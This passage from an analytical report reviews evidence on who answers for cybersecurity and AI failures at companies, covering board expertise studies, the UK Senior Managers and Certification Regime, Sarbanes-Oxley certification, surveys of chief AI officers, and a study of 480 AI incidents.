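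Gao concluded that boards with more cybersecurity experience slowed disclosure, perhaps because they asked for more information before agreeing to a notice. However, Gao measured experience by directors' social ties to board members at companies that had suffered breaches, so a director could score highly by belonging to the same club as one of them. The estimates are also too extreme to believe. In the main model, a one-unit rise in the board's score cuts the chance of filing by more than 99.99%, which usually means that hardly any companies with a high score filed.

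### What boards ask, and what they miss

*Inexpert Supervision*, a field study based on interviews with 20 directors, 11 executives and 7 consultants, helps explain why a committee might not find problems sooner. Boards received the security chief's report yearly, quarterly or, in some cases, every two months. Directors without expertise often asked "How are we doing?" or, after a breach at another company made the news, "Could that happen to us?" Some took their questions from lists published by professional bodies, and one security chief gave the board a list of questions to ask.

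Directors without expertise often couldn't judge the answer to their first question or ask a useful follow-up. One expert director called these briefings "a dialogue of the deaf". For example, a security chief can truthfully tell the board that the company detected every attack it knows about. An experienced director might then ask when the last five intrusions began, when staff noticed them, and whether an outsider noticed first.

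All five expert directors said expertise substantially affects the questions a board asks, as did 12 of the 13 executives and consultants whose views the researchers could classify. Only three of 13 non-expert directors agreed. Expert directors have an interest in believing that boards need experts, but directors without expertise would have trouble noticing the questions they didn't ask.

At one company, an expert director, who was also a chief information officer, asked for an independent review of the company's security without having a particular problem in mind. The security chief later said the company wouldn't have done the review otherwise, and that the review had forced the team to work out how to measure its own progress. At another company, a non-expert director met the technology executives every two months, and the chief information officer described the meetings as three or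 four hours of training for the director.

Boards also depend on the executive for bad news. One security chief recalled a former boss who always wanted the company's performance painted "in the best possible light" for the board. The researchers asked 33 other security chiefs what share of their profession filters reports to make themselves or their superiors look better, and the median answer was 40%. These were impressions of other people's behaviour, but they suggest that reporting by one accountable executive can fail if the committee receiving the reports has no other source of information. An internal auditor or outside tester who reports to the committee separately would help.

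### How a fair comparison might work

The closest studies examined executives' expertise alongside boards' expertise or committees, but did not measure detection time. Haislip and colleagues tested whether a technology committee had a stronger association with reported breaches than a chief executive with IT expertise, and found no significant difference. Li and colleagues also studied chief executives and boards together, but measured breach risk. A 2020 study by Haislip, Karim, Lin and Pinsker examined the timing of company filings in general. According to Gao, it found that IT expertise speeds up filings unrelated to cybersecurity. None of these studies identified who was accountable for finding a breach or who could declare an incident.

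A company can test its own arrangement without waiting for better research. If it hires testers to break in on a date that the security team doesn't know, it will know exactly when the breach began, which is often unclear in real breaches. It can then time how long staff take to notice, how long they take to reach someone who can disconnect the system, and how long that person takes to decide. Running the test with an executive in charge and then with a committee would give a rough comparison, provided the break-ins are equally hard to spot.

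In NACD's *2025 Public Company Board Practices Oversight Survey* (2025), 71% of boards had reviewed their company's breach response plan in the past year, but only 33% had taken part in a test of it.

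## Do laws that hold a named manager personally answerable change what firms do?

Laws that hold named managers personally answerable have changed how financial firms record who is responsible for what, and most managers who work under them think behaviour has improved. It is unclear whether these laws have reduced misconduct or losses. Under such laws, known as individual accountability regimes, authorities can punish a named manager for failures in the area assigned to them. Britain was one of the first countries to adopt a broad regime, the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in March 2016.

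### How the British regime works

In 2013, a parliamentary commission concluded that senior bankers had avoided blame for the financial crisis by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. It wrote that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". Two regulators run the regime that followed. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how firms treat customers and markets. The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) describes the main parts:

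- The regulators must approve a firm's most senior decision-makers before they start. These include the chief executive, the finance chief and the directors who chair the main board committees.
- Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and the firm draws up a map of how they fit together. The firm must also allocate certain duties, such as outsourcing and whistleblowing, to someone on the list.
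- Senior managers must take reasonable steps to control their part of the business and keep it within the rules, including when they delegate the work.
- Firms must certify every year that other staff who could do serious damage are fit for their jobs.

If a firm breaks a rule, the regulator can punish the senior manager in charge of that area, but it has to show that the manager didn't take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that post. The government planned to make managers prove they had taken such steps, but dropped the idea before the regime began. Penalties include fines and bans from the industry.

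Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to decide refund claims from fraud victims, and the agent wrongly refuses thousands of claims. The regulator would ask whether the head of operations had insisted on tests with real claims, looked at the complaints, and made sure that someone could switch the agent off. The wrong refusals alone would not make the head of operations liable. The law holds them accountable for the process, although regulators usually investigate only after a bad outcome.

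Australia's Banking Executive Accountability Regime covered the largest banks from July 2018 and the rest a year later. It required banks to assign responsibilities to named executives, but relied on withheld bonuses and disqualification instead of fines on individuals. A public inquiry into financial misconduct recommended extending the regime beyond banks, according to A-Team Insight's *Australia Expands Accountability Regime*. The Financial Accountability Regime replaced it for banks in March 2024 and added insurers and pension funds a year later.

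### What managers say has changed

The PRA surveyed 140 of the firms it regulates in early 2020, and 120 replied. It also surveyed its own supervisors and used an employee survey by the Banking Standards Board, an industry body.

| Finding | Result | Who judged |
|---|---|---|
| The regime has improved behaviour in the industry | 94% | Senior managers who oversaw the regime at their firms |
| The regime has improved behaviour in the industry | 96% | Units that put the regime into practice |
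| Handovers between managers have improved | 94% | The same units |
| Culture has improved | 71% | The same units |
| Misconduct reporting has improved | 61% | The same units |
| The industry has become more risk-averse | About 50% | The same units |
| The regime has helped supervisors hold individuals to account | About 70% | PRA supervisors |
| Senior leaders take responsibility, especially when things go wrong | 58% in 2016, 66% in 2019 | Bank employees |

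The PRA sent its survey questions to the people responsible for making the regime work, so they were in effect judging their own work, and doing so for their regulator. The PRA itself advises some caution because it regulates the respondents' firms. These problems matter more than the sample size. In *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, Reid objects that the PRA surveyed less than 10% of the 1,500 institutions it regulates, but 120 replies would be enough if the firms were typical, with a margin of error of about four percentage points on a figure of 95%.

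The firms reported more improvement in handovers than in culture or misconduct reporting. A new head of operations who inherits a written list of the refund agent's known faults can fix them sooner than one who has to find them again. But firms can improve handover notes without treating customers any better.

The employee survey is more persuasive, because most respondents had no role in running the regime. But the Banking Standards Board surveyed a growing range of banks over those years, so some of the rise could come from the banks added later. The survey also had no comparison group outside the regime. In 2019, a third of employees still didn't agree that their leaders took responsibility.

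The FCA's 2019 review of banks had similar weaknesses. Behavox's *FCA Releases SM&CR Banking Stocktake Report* (2019) says the regulator interviewed 45 people at 15 firms, and Worksmart's *FCA's SMCR Stocktake Report* says it did not check their accounts against documents. UK Finance, the banking trade body, surveyed its members and reported in *SMCR* that senior managers understood how they could be held to account, but that some complained the regime had led firms to concentrate on recording decisions instead of looking at their culture.

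The rise in risk aversion could be good or bad. An executive who fears a fine may delay deploying an untested agent, or may approve it and ask for more signatures. Some firms told the PRA that they were more cautious partly because they didn't know what they had to document, which suggests that at least some of the caution produced paperwork.

The Australian evidence comes from university researchers rather than the regulator. In *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?*, Sheedy and Canestrari-Soh (2023) used a survey and 41 interviews with accountable executives and people who reported to them, at 15 organizations. They concluded that the law made executives feel more accountable, which led to more careful and deliberate risk management. In an earlier account of the research, Sheedy reported that the executives whom banks had registered under the law felt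 most accountable, and that feeling accountable was not associated with excessive stress. Stress was instead associated with a gap between the culture a bank professed and the one its executives experienced.

This is useful evidence about how executives felt, but registered executives also hold the most senior jobs, so they would probably feel more scrutiny even without the law. The public inquiry's televised questioning of bank executives in 2018 must also have made many of them more careful. Canestrari-Soh (2021), in *Banking anti-misconduct rules bring bosses into line*, wrote that the regime was working "for now". Later interviews would show whether the effect lasted once the scandals had faded.

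### What happened to misconduct

A convincing test would compare misconduct at firms inside the regime with misconduct at similar firms outside it. Britain's timetable made this possible, because banks joined in 2016 but most firms regulated only by the FCA, such as asset managers and financial advisers, joined in December 2019. Researchers could have used difference-in-differences to compare the two groups between those dates, for example on upheld complaints per 100,000 customers. No such study appears to have been published. It would have to allow for banks finding more of their own misconduct once a named manager was looking for it.

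The PRA's review counted disciplinary reports but did not estimate the regime's effect on misconduct or losses. Firms must tell the regulators when they discipline someone for breaking the conduct rules, whether by a formal warning, suspension, dismissal or pay cut. In about four and a half years, the PRA received 16 such reports about senior managers, who held around 7,850 posts. That is about one report a year for every 2,200 posts.

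Either senior managers hardly ever broke the rules, or firms seldom punished and reported them. The PRA called the number of reports "modest" and planned to remind firms of their duties. Its figures on pay suggest under-reporting. Between 2014 and 2018, firms reported cutting a responsible person's bonus after nearly 400 serious risk events. The two counts cover different years and groups of people, and a firm can cut a bonus without finding misconduct. But given the gap between them, firms may have dealt with some misconduct without reporting it. The PRA also found no evidence that the regime had made pay cuts larger or more frequent.

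Punishment by the regulators was rare too. Between January 2016 and late 2020, the PRA opened investigations into 26 individuals, and the cases that led to action mostly concerned breaches of older rules. By then it had never formally rejected a candidate for a senior post, although firms withdrew 98 applications in the year to September 2020, and some may have done so because they expected a refusal.

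In 2018, regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower. He was the first senior manager they fined under the new rules. The case concerned his own behaviour, so the map of responsibilities hardly mattered.

The case of Carlos Abarca is closer to the problem of AI. Abarca was chief information officer of TSB, a British bank that moved its customers to a new computer platform in April 2018. The platform failed, and many customers couldn't use their accounts properly for weeks. In 2023, the PRA fined Abarca £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to manage the supplier. He had relied too readily on the supplier's assurances that it was prepared. An executive who launches an AI agent because the vendor promises that the agent will answer questions about the returns policy correctly takes much the same risk.

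The fine came five years after the failure and was about one six-hundredth of the £48.65 million that regulators fined TSB itself. Most executives probably care more about the disgrace and the effect on their career than about the money. The government has meanwhile become more concerned about the regime's burden on firms. In *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2025), HM Treasury sought ways to reduce that burden without weakening the regime's overall effect.

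### Signing for the accounts

The United States introduced a narrower form of personal accountability after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company must certify in every annual and quarterly report that they have read it, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, and that they have evaluated the company's disclosure controls. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $5 million. Because the two executives must also vouch for the controls, it is harder for them to claim that nobody told them about a problem.

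In the summer of 2002, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered executives at more than 900 large companies to certify their recent accounts under oath. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, found that share prices barely reacted when executives certified their accounts or failed to. Investors seem to have learned little from the certifications. Certifying could still make an executive more careful the following year, but the study did not test this.

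Companies can make their profits look higher through accounting judgements, for example by assuming that more customers will pay their bills. In *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) found that this kind of manipulation rose from 1987 until the Act and then declined. After the Act, companies instead did more to change their real activities to reach a profit target, for example by cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward.

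An executive can honestly certify the accounts of a company that has cut its research budget to please investors, even though the cut may do more harm than an optimistic assumption about unpaid bills. Executives who must certify that every AI agent has passed its safety tests could respond similarly by choosing easier tests.

We cannot tell how much of the change in firms' behavior after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act came from requiring executives to certify financial reports. The Act also created a new regulator for auditors and required companies to assess their financial controls, and people were watching more closely for fraud after Enron. Nearly all listed companies came under the certification rule at once, so there is no good comparison group.

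The threat of prison also proved hard to carry out. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive to stand trial under the certification rules, was acquitted in 2005, although five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty over the fraud.

### Aviation's rule about money and staff

Aviation regulators try to prevent responsibility without authority by requiring the accountable person to hold specific powers. Under US rules, an airline must name an accountable executive who has final authority over its operations and controls the money and staff they require. This executive signs the safety policy and regularly reviews the airline's safety performance. Other managers run the hazard reports and risk assessments, but the executive must keep ultimate responsibility for safety.

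This rule would disqualify the chief AI officer at many retailers. If that officer has to ask the finance chief for money to hire reviewers, and the head of customer service for permission to stop the refund agent, the accountable executive would have to be someone above all three, probably the chief operating officer or chief executive. But someone that senior has little time and may know nothing about how language models fail. Airlines address this by also requiring managers who report to the accountable executive on safety.

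There is no good estimate of how many accidents aviation's accountable executive rule has prevented. US airlines had to introduce it by 2018 as part of a safety management system that also included formal hazard reporting and risk assessment, so researchers can't easily separate the executive's contribution. An effect would also be hard to find in crash figures, because no US passenger airline had suffered a major fatal crash since 2009. Aviation is therefore a good source for the wording of an AI rule but provides little evidence that the rule would work.

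### Two security chiefs

Personal liability can give an executive a reason to hide bad news. Suppose an executive will lose a £100,000 bonus by reporting a failure, and £300,000 if they hide it and someone finds out. The executive expects to lose less money by hiding the failure if the chance of discovery is below one in three. Prosecuting cover-ups raises the penalty for hiding a failure, and excusing managers who took reasonable steps lowers the penalty for reporting one. Better monitoring raises the chance of discovery if the executive doesn't control the monitors.

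In November 2016, hackers told Uber they had stolen data, which turned out to cover about 57 million riders and drivers. Joe Sullivan, Uber's security chief, had testified ten days earlier to the Federal Trade Commission, which was investigating the company's security after a previous breach. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through a programme meant for researchers who report flaws, and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. Uber disclosed the breach to the public a year later, under a new chief executive, who dismissed Sullivan.

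Prosecutors accused Sullivan of concealing the breach from the commission. In October 2022, a jury found him guilty of obstructing the commission's investigation and of concealing a felony. He received three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025.

Sullivan's crime was covering up the breach, so a security chief who reports one honestly has little to fear from this precedent. But the case also gives some support to those who worry about scapegoats. Travis Kalanick, the chief executive at the time, knew about the payment and never faced charges. Uber avoided prosecution by admitting what had happened and cooperating with the case against Sullivan.

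Russian hackers put malicious code into updates of SolarWinds' software and used it to get into the networks of US government agencies and other customers. In October 2023, the SEC sued the company and its head of security, Timothy Brown, accusing them of misleading investors in public statements about how well the company protected itself. It did not sue the chief executive or the finance chief. A judge dismissed most of the claims in July 2024, but let the SEC pursue its claim that a security statement on the company's website was fraudulent. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025, and said that this didn't necessarily reflect its position on any other case.

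Brown spent two years defending a fraud case, although no court found that Brown had done anything wrong. The SEC's evidence may worry other executives more than the outcome, because it included internal messages and presentations in which Brown and colleagues had described weaknesses in the company's security. A security chief could respond by correcting the company's website, which would help investors, or by no longer putting warnings in writing, which would make the next failure harder to prevent. Someone accountable for an AI agent has the same choice when the agent does badly in a test while the sales team is still advertising it as reliable.

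Neither case can show which response is more common. Two famous prosecutions out of many thousands of breaches are weak evidence of an ordinary executive's chance of punishment. To learn whether such cases deter concealment, researchers would need to know how many breaches executives hid before and after the prosecutions, but hidden breaches are missing from the data.

### Who answers for AI at a British bank

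Britain's senior managers regime has no separate AI post, and regulators don't plan to create one. When they asked the industry whether they should, firms objected that the existing rules were enough and the regulators agreed, according to FD Capital's *AI, Accountability and SM&CR for Finance Leaders*, a recruiter's guide. Responsibility for AI therefore falls on the senior managers who already run the areas where a firm uses it. At many firms, that probably includes the head of operations, whose post covers internal operations and technology, according to the PRA.

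In *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), published in January, Parliament's Treasury Committee criticized the regulators for a "wait and see" approach. It wanted the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year, including on how much assurance senior managers need about an AI system before they can rely on it. Davidson (2026), in *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers*, reported that lawyers also wanted clarity, with calls for the FCA to close gaps that could leave managers liable for AI failures.

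In April, the Treasury, the FCA and the Bank of England rejected the committee's description, arguing that their existing rules already applied to AI (Financial Institutions News, *Regulators reject AI "wait and see" criticism*, 2026). The Mills Review, which the FCA set up to study AI in retail finance, broadly agreed that summer, finding that the overall framework "remains sound" (quoted in Slaughter and May, *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services*, 2026). But it expected the senior managers regime to come under increasing pressure as AI moves from helping staff to acting by itself, according to the law firm Freshfields (2026).

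The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, gives examples of good and poor practice drawn from the regulator's supervision and from firms' AI testing that it oversaw. The guidance mainly covers governance and accountability, the treatment of customers, and operational resilience, according to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026). David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, thought the examples did little to clarify what the regulator expects, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026).

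On 24 November, the FCA added a page on AI agents, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). The FCA reminded firms that their obligations remain with the business and its senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). The page is also for technology providers, but the senior managers regime covers only financial firms. If a bank buys its refund agent from a software company, the regime covers the bank's head of operations but usually nobody at the software company.

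The case for a dedicated AI responsibility is that an agent can cross the boundaries between existing responsibilities. Suppose an agent answers complaints, checks customers' identities and pays refunds. The managers in charge of complaints, financial crime and payments could each show that they had taken reasonable steps in their own area, even if nobody had tested how the three tasks work together. A named person would at least have to keep a list of the bank's agents and notice which ones had no owner. The PRA has already told firms to assign responsibility for other new risks, including climate change and crypto assets, to senior managers, and most firms in its survey found such guidance helpful.

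The main argument against naming an AI executive is that this person would often answer for decisions that others control. The head of lending decides how many loans to approve and can usually stop using a credit model. If the AI executive were answerable for the model, the head of lending might check it less carefully, as some researchers think traders did once banks had appointed chief risk officers. PA Consulting's *Is agentic AI the greatest test of the SMCR so far?* argues that the regime has never expected managers to do everything themselves and already copes with outsourcing and complex technology. Banks have long used complicated statistical models while holding the business that uses them accountable.

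Recruitment could be another problem. Most firms told the PRA that the regime hadn't made posts hard to fill, but a few had trouble finding heads of operations because the job was so broad, and some struggled to recruit from technology companies. Adding every AI system to one person's statement of responsibilities would make that worse, because few good candidates will accept personal liability for systems throughout a bank unless they can also stop those systems.

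The regulators could address much of the argument for a dedicated role without creating a new post, because they can already require firms under the regime to assign a particular duty to an existing senior manager. They could make one manager answerable for knowing which agents the bank runs, who owns each one and how staff can stop them, and leave the heads of lending, payments and complaints answerable for what the agents do. If the fraud-refund agent went wrong, the head of operations would have to explain the thousands of refusals. The manager responsible for keeping track of the agents would have to explain only if nobody had known whom to call.

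## What has been measured about chief AI officers?

Surveys have measured how many companies have a chief AI officer, whom these officers report to and the returns on their companies' AI investments. None of the main surveys compares AI incidents, detection times or penalties at companies with and without a chief AI officer. A few cover topics closer to safety, such as the cost of AI errors or the quality of governance. One study searched reports of 480 incidents for signs of accountability but did not record whether the companies had a chief AI officer.

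### Three companies in four, or two in five?

According to IBM Institute for Business Value's *Rewiring the C-suite* (2026), 76% of organizations have a chief AI officer, up from 26% in 2025. If both figures are accurate, half of all organizations created the post in about a year.

The two percentages come from different kinds of survey. For the 2026 figure, IBM and the consultancy Oxford Economics surveyed 2,000 chief executives and equivalent leaders between February and April. Half of their organizations had revenue or budgets above $5.8 billion, and nearly four in five were listed on a stock exchange. The 26% comes from IBM Institute for Business Value's *Solving the AI ROI puzzle* (2025), a survey of 624 chief AI officers "or equivalents". IBM contacted more than 2,300 organizations to find them, and 26% said they had such an officer. IBM doesn't explain whether it counted organizations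 that never replied as not having one. If it did, the figure would be too low.

Other surveys give very different answers.

| Survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IBM, early 2025 | More than 2,300 organizations contacted | 26% have a chief AI officer |
| Amazon Web Services, 2025 | 3,739 senior IT decision-makers | 60% have one |
| AI & Data Leadership benchmark, early 2026 | Nearly 110 very large companies | About 39% have one |
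| IBM, February to April 2026 | 2,000 chief executives | 76% have one |
| Futurum Group | 820 decision-makers | About 14% have one as the main decision-maker on AI |

Fortune (2025) reported an Amazon Web Services survey in which 60% of organizations had a chief AI officer, 34 percentage points more than the 26% IBM reported the same year. The choice of survey can therefore matter more than a year of growth. Another 26% of the organizations in Amazon's survey planned to create the post in 2026. If they all did, the share would reach 86%, 10 points above IBM's 76%.

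The figure of about 39% appears to come from an annual survey of Fortune 1000 companies and global brands, which Data Privacy and Security Insider's *The State of AI* (2026) summarizes. The sample of 110 companies gives a margin of error of about nine points either way, so chance alone can't explain the gap between 39% and 76%. A better explanation may be that companies count the role differently. Of those surveyed, 90% already had a chief data officer, and if that person also runs AI, some companies will report having a chief AI officer and others won't.

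IBM itself would have trouble saying whether it has a chief AI officer. According to IBM's *The rise and ROI of the chief AI officer* (2026), the company doesn't have one, but several employees named Joanne Wright, the head of transformation and operations, as the equivalent. Asked whether that was right, Wright replied, "Yes and no." Other companies combine the post with another job, as at SAP, where the chief AI officer is also the chief technology officer.

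The lowest figure comes from Futurum Group, which asked the narrower question of who makes the main decisions about AI. A chief AI officer did so at 29.4% of the 109 organizations most advanced in AI and at 11.5% of the other 711, which works out to about 14% overall. A company can therefore have a chief AI officer while someone else decides what it deploys.

The share of companies with a chief AI officer has almost certainly grown since 2023, when a survey that IBM cites put it at 11%. But the increase from 26% to 76% is too uncertain to use in a study of safety. A researcher who linked that increase to a change in AI incidents over the same year would be comparing two groups of companies that answered different surveys.

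### Where formal responsibility sits

The surveys above mostly cover large companies, which can afford another executive. In *Where Are the AI Governance Roles?*, Frimpong and Botchey (2026) surveyed 351 organizations across six world regions, in sectors including banking, mining and government. They asked about chief AI officers, ethics officers, algorithm auditors and AI governance committees, and about the seniority, reporting lines, authority and resources of each role.

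Frimpong and Botchey found that executive posts and specialist auditors were rare, and that many organizations used AI without any formal governance role. The roles that did exist often lacked authority, money or a connection to senior management. They sorted the organizations into four profiles, which they call Governance Absence, Symbolic Governance, Operational Governance and Institutionalised Governance, and found that few organizations had mature arrangements.

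The researchers' sample probably makes formal roles look more common than they are. Over seven months, they searched company websites, job advertisements and professional networks for phrases such as "AI governance committee" and "CAIO". They included organizations that were using AI, had made public commitments to responsible AI or were recruiting for governance jobs, and they encouraged people to forward the questionnaire. An organization that advertises for an AI ethics officer is more likely than most to have one. The finding that executive posts were rare is more convincing because the sample favored organizations interested in AI governance.

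The study describes governance arrangements, not their results, so it doesn't show whether organizations with symbolic governance had more incidents than those with none. They might have had more if the title made other managers complacent, as may have happened at banks.

### Whom they report to, and what they are for

Most chief AI officers are senior enough to influence decisions. In the 2025 survey by the IBM Institute for Business Value, 57% reported directly to the chief executive or the board, and 61% controlled the AI budget. Three-quarters said that other executives consulted them on important AI decisions. The average officer had a team of five, whether the company was still running pilots or had deployed AI widely. Five people may be enough to write standards, but they can't review many of the refund requests that an AI agent refuses.

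The officers said their companies had created the post mainly to direct AI strategy and speed up adoption. IBM ranked eleven of their responsibilities by importance, including managing the budget, building the business case and winning over other executives. None of the eleven was about safety, ethics or compliance. A longer list of tasks did include ensuring compliance with AI ethics and governance, but IBM notes that companies may not see these issues as the chief AI officer's direct responsibility.

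The survey measured officers' mandates rather than their pay, so it doesn't show how many have a numerical target for adoption or lose part of their bonus if they miss it. IBM advises chief executives to tie the officer's ownership of the AI budget to return on investment and to make the officer accountable for ethical and secure AI. An officer with both responsibilities would find it much easier to show the return than the harm avoided.

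A chief AI officer can come from risk management rather than from the side of the business that wants to go faster. AllianceBernstein's first chief AI officer had been the asset manager's chief risk officer and chief data scientist, according to Fortune. Someone with that background may be quicker to ask what could go wrong. But the chief executive and chief operating officer had asked for a full-time focus on AI, and the new officer spoke of reimagining how the firm works.

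A chief AI officer may not be the accountable executive. In its 2026 report, the IBM Institute for Business Value recommends giving the officer authority over AI priorities, standards and the release of funds, "but not ownership of business results". The heads of business units would remain accountable for outcomes. For the refund agent, the chief AI officer could refuse to fund a launch without proper tests, but the head of customer service would have to explain the six weeks of wrongful refusals. This division of work is reasonable and resembles how British banks handle AI under the senior managers regime. A survey of how many companies have a chief AI officer therefore doesn't show how many have made one person answerable for harm.

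PwC (2025) surveyed 310 US business leaders and reports that organizations are moving from shared committees to clear lines of accountability. The accountable person could just as easily be a product manager as a chief AI officer, so this trend could continue even if companies stopped using the chief AI officer title.

### Why a 36% higher return is not a safety result

IBM reported that companies whose chief AI officer ran a centralized or "hub-and-spoke" model earned a 36% higher return on AI spending than decentralized companies. In a hub-and-spoke model, a central team sets strategy and standards while business units build and run their own systems. The 36% is a relative difference, so if decentralized companies earned a 10% return, the others would have earned 13.6%.

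All the companies in this comparison had a chief AI officer, so it can't show whether having one helps. IBM reports a smaller difference between organizations with and without one. Those with a chief AI officer reported a 10% greater return in the 2025 study, and 5% in IBM's 2026 article. Companies that are good at using AI may be more likely to appoint someone to run it, so the officer may not have caused even these differences.

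Company maturity could also explain much of the 36%. The IBM Institute for Business Value found that companies generally become more centralized as they move from pilots to wide use. A company still running pilots has spent money and earned little, whoever is in charge. It would tend to have both a decentralized model and a poor return, even if neither caused the other.

The returns are also uncertain. In the same survey, 68% of chief AI officers said they start projects even when they can't assess the impact. Their estimates of returns must therefore include some guesswork, and officers whose job is to produce returns have a reason to overestimate them.

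A failure can raise the measured return on AI spending. Suppose a retailer spends £1 million on its refund agent and saves £1.2 million in staff costs, for a return of 20%. If the agent also wrongly refuses 3,000 refunds of £50 each, the retailer keeps another £150,000 and the return rises to 35%. The return falls again only if customers complain, the regulator notices, or an employee finds the mistake. A company with poor monitoring could report the higher figure for years.

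Centralized and hub-and-spoke companies also moved twice as many pilots into production. This may be good for business, but if the rate of incidents per system stayed the same, these companies would have more incidents.

### Surveys that come closer to safety

*AI in motion* (IBM Institute for Business Value, 2026) reports a result that seems much closer to a measure of safety. It estimates from a survey of 1,006 senior executives that a company with $20 billion in revenue loses about $140 million a year to "AI irregularities", and that weak governance causes half the loss. Companies with "orchestration-led governance" had 29% lower costs from irregularities.

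Orchestration here means using a software platform to track and control a company's AI models and agents while they run. A company can buy such a platform with or without a chief AI officer. IBM, which sells orchestration software, repeats the 29% figure in its article on the value of chief AI officers, so a hurried reader could easily attribute it to the officer.

The measure is broad, because irregularities include duplicated projects and uncoordinated deployments as well as errors and bias. Two departments that buy the same chatbot waste money without harming any customers. The estimates must also be rough, because only 27% of organizations knew where they were using AI and only 18% kept an up-to-date inventory. A company that doesn't know it has a refund agent can't calculate the cost of the agent's mistakes. Better tracking might reduce irregularities, or it might only lower the estimates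 by making them more accurate.

McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) comes closest to addressing this report's question. McKinsey surveyed about 500 organizations in December 2025 and January 2026 and scored the maturity of their responsible AI practices on a four-level scale. Organizations with clear ownership of responsible AI averaged 2.6, compared with 1.8 for those without a clearly accountable function.

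That is a large difference on such a short scale, but part of it comes from how McKinsey defines the score. Governance is one of the five things scored, so an organization that assigns responsibility has already done some of what earns a high score. The organizations with the best scores also included those that gave responsibility to internal audit or ethics teams. This result, like Thompson's argument about many hands, supports assigning responsibility clearly more than it supports naming a single executive.

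McKinsey also asked about incidents, and about 8% of organizations reported having had one, roughly the same as a year earlier. Almost 60% of those rated their response as no better than satisfactory. McKinsey doesn't break the incidents down by who was responsible for AI. Even if it did, the sample would be only about 40 organizations (8% of 500), and those with clear ownership might report more incidents because someone was recording them.

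### What 480 incidents can show

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, studied failures rather than companies, to see whether the safeguards that regulators expect were visible when deployed AI systems went wrong. They took 1,365 records from the public AI Incident Database and kept the relevant ones from 2020 to 2026. After they removed deliberate misuse, misinformation, scams, copyright disputes and similar cases, 480 incidents remained.

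The researchers compared each incident with duties from the EU AI Act, the GDPR, and a voluntary framework for managing AI risk from NIST, the US standards institute. They mainly used keyword coding, in which software searches the text for words associated with each duty. For example, words about recalls, suspensions and shutdowns counted as signs that a company had withdrawn a system. The software then classed the incident as compliant, partially compliant, non-compliant or lacking enough evidence.

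| What the researchers looked for | Share of the 480 incidents |
|---|---|
| Recall, suspension or removal of the system | 57.5% |
| Continuous monitoring | 9.4% |
| Accountability structures | 8.5% |
| Detection by internal monitoring | 5.0% |

While 8.5% of incidents showed signs of accountability structures, the other 91.5% showed none. Mumtaz and colleagues list the structures as "absent" in those incidents, but their method can only establish that the reports didn't mention them. A journalist writing about a chatbot that invented a refund policy will probably interview the customer and ask the company for comment, but is unlikely to mention that the company has an AI committee.

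If half the companies had a named executive or committee, and reporters mentioned it in one case out of six, about 8% of the reports would show an accountability structure, which is almost exactly what the researchers found. The same figure could also arise if one company in ten had such a structure and reporters nearly always mentioned it, and the data don't show which is the case.

Keyword matching can also produce the opposite error, finding accountability where there is none. The software treated words about responsibility and investigation as signs of accountability, so a report that the police had opened an investigation could count in the company's favour even if the company had made nobody responsible.

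#### How few failures companies found themselves

Internal monitoring revealed only 24 of the 480 incidents, while journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits revealed the rest. At first sight, companies appear to find just one in twenty of their own failures.

This almost certainly understates the share of incidents that companies find themselves, because an incident has to become public to enter the database. Suppose companies have 100 incidents. They find 60 and fix them quietly, so only two of those reach the news. Outsiders find the other 40, and all of those are reported. Companies would have found only two of the 42 incidents in the database, or about 5%, even though they found 60% of all incidents. In the study of AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, automated monitors caught more than 60% of incidents. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that their database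 probably misses many failures that companies found and fixed.

#### The 17-fold gap

The study's most striking result concerns the EU AI Act's requirement to monitor high-risk systems after launch. Mumtaz and colleagues classed 21 of the 24 internally detected incidents (87.5%) as compliant or partially compliant, compared with 24 of the other 456 (5.3%).

Much of this gap follows from how they measured compliance. They judged whether a company had monitored its system partly by how the incident was detected. An incident detected by internal monitoring already had evidence of monitoring, whereas one detected by a customer needed other evidence in the text.

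Suppose two retailers use the same monitoring software on their refund agents, and it raises an alert at both on Monday. The first retailer announces the problem that afternoon, and the report credits its monitoring. At the second, a newspaper publishes a customer's story before anyone reads the alert, and the article doesn't mention the software. The first incident would probably count as compliant and the second as non-compliant, even though both retailers had the same monitoring. The second retailer's problem is that nobody read the alert in time.

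The researchers' finding that the difference is extremely unlikely to be due to chance is true but not very informative. Their test checks whether detection and compliance are related, and the scoring method guarantees that they are. Their other comparison gives some idea of how much the method matters. Under the NIST framework, which covers responses and communication as well as monitoring, 95.8% of internally detected incidents scored well, compared with 58.1% of the rest, a ratio of 1.65 rather than 17. Even this measure includes words about monitoring, so the true gap could be smaller.

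"Non-compliant" also does not mean that a company broke the law. The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, so a company whose system failed in 2021 could not have violated it. Mumtaz and colleagues say they were looking for evidence of safeguards, not making legal judgments. They also warn that companies with internal monitoring may be better run in other ways.

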